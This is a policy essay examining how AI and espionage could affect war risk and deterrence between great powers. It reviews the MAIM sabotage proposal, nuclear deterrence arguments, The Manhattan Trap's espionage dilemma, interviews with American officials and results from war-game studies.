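Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, is less worried about war than Brundage is. He points out that states and leaders have always hated each other, yet wars between states are rare, particularly since 1945. To cause one, AI would have to give leaders both a reason to attack and the belief that attacking would turn out better than holding back.

He doesn't expect better information to prevent every such mistake. Major wars, he writes, often happen because clever leaders with reasonably good information decide badly. This weakens the hope that AI-assisted spying will keep the peace, since leaders can still misjudge what to do with good intelligence. His example of desperation is Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they thought they were about to lose the race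 to AGI for good.

Such beliefs also come from public statements. AI companies have strong reasons to describe their products as world-changing, since that attracts investors, and foreign governments read the same announcements. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI would do for its armed forces, but admits that the US government has a small voice compared with the companies. The government doesn't always urge restraint either. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which, taken literally, would lead a Chinese analyst to report that second place is worthless.

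Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into protecting them, threatening retaliation and making peace more attractive, and he shows how these approaches conflict. Defences keep rivals out, but a state may reassure a rival more by staying vulnerable to it. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but also gives the other side better tools for an attack. Attribution, the ability to work out who carried out a covert attack, is a job for intelligence services, and Mueller finds it useful under every approach.

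### Do nuclear weapons make mistakes matter less?

Fearon thinks that nuclear powers have less to fear from a rival's AI than most people in the debate assume. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its bombs make an invasion too dangerous to attempt.

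He compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which strength decides, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a stronger one. AI would change this only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A threatened state could get around a missile defence by using weapons that change course unpredictably, releasing undersea drones near ports, or smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country and leaving them there. Russia, worried about American missile defences, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, missile submarines could move into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, a suggestion that Fearon credits to a colleague, Andrew Lim.

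Arithmetic supports Fearon's doubts about a disarming first strike. A strike in which 1,000 independent steps all had to work would succeed about 90% of the time if each step worked 99.99% of the time, and 37% of the time if each worked 99.9% of the time. An attacker who could not rehearse the strike would struggle to know which figure was closer to the truth.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power makes a smaller mistake by misjudging its rival's AI than by misjudging how much the rival cares about the disputed territory. Its spies would then do better to eavesdrop on the rival's cabinet than to steal the results of its AI tests.

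He acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons, and that it applies more weakly to territory a nuclear power cares less about. He mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks an AI that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks could greatly help an attacker, at least for a time, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

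Fearon's countermeasures also depend on intelligence. A navy would move its submarines into a lake only if it knew, or strongly suspected, that someone could find them at sea. If its spies missed the breakthrough, it would keep sending them out. Nuclear deterrence may survive advanced AI in the long run but still go through a dangerous period when one side doesn't know it needs to adapt.

Another objection is that leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon largely accepts this, since he thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause nuclear war than a cold decision to strike.

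Rendall and colleagues also compare people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas who ask how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies to this sort of argument that if a writer can give AI any power they like, the only policy that makes sense is destroying it everywhere. That is a good reason not to plan around unlimited powers, but it doesn't establish where the limits are.

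### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. They say any state that tried should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling its training runs, then with open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think sabotage is easy enough that the United States and China are already in this position.

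The threat of sabotage depends on good spying, because a state has to know in time that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage works and looks justified only during a three-month window before a project succeeds, and that a spy's estimate of the date could be wrong by up to six months either way, with every error equally likely. A state that aims for the middle of the window would hit it a quarter of the time. It would attack before the project was a threat three times in eight, and too late three times in eight.

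Poor spying also weakens the threat of sabotage. If a state sabotages 60% of real bids but also, by mistake, 20% of ordinary commercial projects, a rival that makes a bid raises its risk of sabotage by only 40 percentage points. If both rates are 50%, a bid adds no risk, so the threat does not deter the rival.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt the plan's comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project crosses no such visible line as it becomes dangerous, and an attack might only delay it. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country is also hard to believe.

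David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, is more sympathetic to the aim. He argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan needs changes before it could deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues put the main red line at the point where AI improves itself by doing AI research on its own. By then, rivals might have little time to notice and act, so he wants earlier lines that are easier to observe.

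Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A limit on data centre size would be fairly easy to monitor, because analysts can see very large data centres from orbit, but it would also affect companies that only wanted to sell chatbots. A line at self-improvement would cover the right projects, but crossing it would be almost invisible from outside. Wherever the line is drawn, states would still need spies inside the laboratories.

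Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise another objection to the analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They note that mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage means striking first at something a rival is still building. Mueller cites this commentary when he argues that the threat of sabotage in return wouldn't stop a losing state from sabotaging the leader. Such a state might gladly lose its own AI projects if the leader lost better ones, like a chess player who trades a rook for a queen.

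Mueller also considers whether the leading country could leave its AI projects open to attack on purpose, to reassure its rivals. This would be difficult for the United States because its AI industry is huge, has a lot of duplication and is privately owned.

Planted code also depends on secrecy, so a saboteur who reveals it to deter a rival risks losing it. A vague threat carries less of that risk, but the rival can ignore it more easily.

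*Superintelligence Strategy* also urges states to keep model weights away from terrorists, which conflicts with the threat of sabotage. A laboratory that nobody could break into would be safe from terrorists, but rival governments could no longer watch or damage it. The two aims are compatible only at around SL3 on RAND's scale, a level that should stop criminals but not leading state hackers. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at roughly that level. However, an intelligence service able to sabotage a model at that level could probably copy it as well.

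### The espionage dilemma, half by half

*The Manhattan Trap* uses an espionage dilemma to argue against racing to build superintelligence at all. It accepts, for the sake of argument, race supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Rivals could then keep pace if the leading state's secrets leaked, and would have a reason to attack if they didn't.

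Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out and reject each. The rivals might not have realized what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but they think this unlikely given the energy, supplies and researchers such a project needs. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

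The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Soviet spies saved their country a year or two on the atomic bomb, but the United States still had a monopoly for four years. A thief who copies a model gets only the version that exists on the day of the theft. Brundage thinks other states will stay close behind by stealing, but he expects computing power to be their main limit. Epoch AI's estimate implies that this limit would be severe for China if it relied on Huawei's chips.

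The assumption that superintelligence would bring a sudden, decisive advantage weakens this half of the argument further, because a thief three months behind might already be too late to stop the leader from gaining that advantage. Theft cancels a lead most reliably when progress is gradual, and in that case the lead would not have been decisive anyway.

Past attacks on nuclear sites suggest that nuclear weapons deter open attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those countries had nuclear weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack the nuclear sites of China, which did have them, but it did not. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state could choose a limited attack, such as a cyberattack, and hope to keep the war small. Rendall and colleagues add that the United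 States accepted a real risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 to avoid a shift in power. Nuclear weapons make an open attack unlikely, but they do much less to prevent a covert one.

Tighter security could make a project easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme measures would probably concentrate it in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage. Such measures would also put off some of the talented people the project needs.

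*The Manhattan Trap* uses an example to show how a government's estimate of its rival can determine whether it builds a superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build. A spy who persuaded them that the chance of China building one was only 5% would reverse the decision.

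Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their table gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0. Read in the usual way, the table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but that would remove the dilemma, so the 2 presumably belongs to the racer. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Spying would hardly matter, because a state should race only if it is nearly certain that its rival will.

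That result depends on treating being left behind as only slightly worse than a race, but the rest of their argument treats it as a threat to the state's survival. If being left behind counts as −50 instead of 0, a state should hold back only when it is at least 86% sure that its rival is holding back too. Few governments have been that sure about an enemy's secret programmes without inspectors, so the hope of cooperation depends much more on verification than the table suggests.

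### What officials told OpenAI

Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people for speaking with them, including three officials from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, former deputy national security advisers, retired generals and the head of RAND. The group is well informed but narrow. Nearly all of them have worked in or around the American government, one is OpenAI's own chief economist, and none speaks for China or Russia. Pruet and colleagues don't report their questions or how many people held each view, so the paper is better read as a record of what worries experienced American officials than as a survey.

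None of the officials expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change security. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear from some people that AI will end the human race and from others that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought the problem was a lack of "visceral belief" more than a lack of information. If so, a government could have an accurate report on a rival's AI and still not act on it, because none of its leaders felt that it was real.

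Pruet and colleagues warn that better awareness can encourage adventurism by making a state confident of victory. They cite earlier literature for this warning and don't attribute it to anyone they interviewed. They add that other states' good awareness may expose a state's own defences, while a state with poor awareness of its rivals may attack out of fear or fail to notice that its position is slipping.

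Pruet and colleagues also explain how knowing the limits of a rival's AI could tempt a state to set traps. As in chess, a trap relies on a move that looks good to a player who doesn't calculate far enough ahead. If a state learns that its rival's AI plans only a few steps ahead, it can set traps that the rival won't see, perhaps in the way it moves supplies. They think this could become worthwhile even for a state that doesn't want to escalate. But if the rival has hidden a better planner, it could turn the trap against the state that set it.

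Pruet and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about AI may have produced a period of "false stability", in which governments do little because they don't know what to prepare for. Kreps, by contrast, sees the present ignorance as the danger. They could both be right if ignorance discourages costly preparations in quiet years and causes misjudgements in a crisis. In that case, the timing of a discovery would matter as much as its accuracy. Pruet and colleagues still want AI laboratories to reduce the uncertainty quickly, so that there is more time to adapt. OpenAI would benefit from the larger role this gives to AI companies, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

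### What players do

War games put people in the position of leaders and record their choices. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act for governments and companies developing increasingly powerful AI. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, teams that fall behind regularly turn to direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that, without a treaty to protect other states afterwards, a team may see the leading team's use of radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence. They also report that cybersecurity was repeatedly important.

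This fits the second half of the espionage dilemma, but the game's designers decided how powerful the AI would be. If the rules make winning the race decisive, a losing team that goes to war may simply be responding sensibly to those rules. The findings also come from the facilitators' experience, not from an experiment. Showing whether spying helps would require giving half of the losing teams an accurate report on the leader and the other half a vague one.

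*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game that is relevant to Brundage's flash war. Its players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines are worse than people at understanding the signals an enemy sends to calm a crisis. Knowing how strong the enemy's systems are wouldn't solve that problem, because the machines could still misread the enemy's intentions.

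The best experiment on knowledge of a rival's weakness was a nuclear crisis game that didn't involve AI. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players act as leaders of a nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a similar weakness.

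Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, although some wanted to automate the decision to launch or delegate it to lower commanders. Their restraint gives some support to Fearon's idea that doubt about one's own networks makes a commander cautious. The teams with a way into the enemy's system worried the researchers more, because overconfidence in the hack encouraged them to campaign more aggressively against the enemy's nuclear forces. This is the adventurism that Pruet and colleagues warn of. If AI finds more ways into military networks, more real leaders will be in the same position as these teams.

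With 580 players, this study is unusually large. Most war games run only a handful of times, so chance can produce a striking result. Suppose two versions of a game each run ten times, and war breaks out in six sessions of one and three of the other. If both versions were equally likely to lead to war, a gap at least that wide would still appear about a quarter of the time.

Running more sessions would not remove the differences between the players and real heads of government. Players know that the country is fictional and that their decisions have no real consequences. They also have to accept the information the organisers give them, so a team told that it can disable the enemy's nuclear command has no reason to doubt it. A real president would hear the same claim from an intelligence chief, who might be relying on an AI system's analysis, and could ask how anyone knew.
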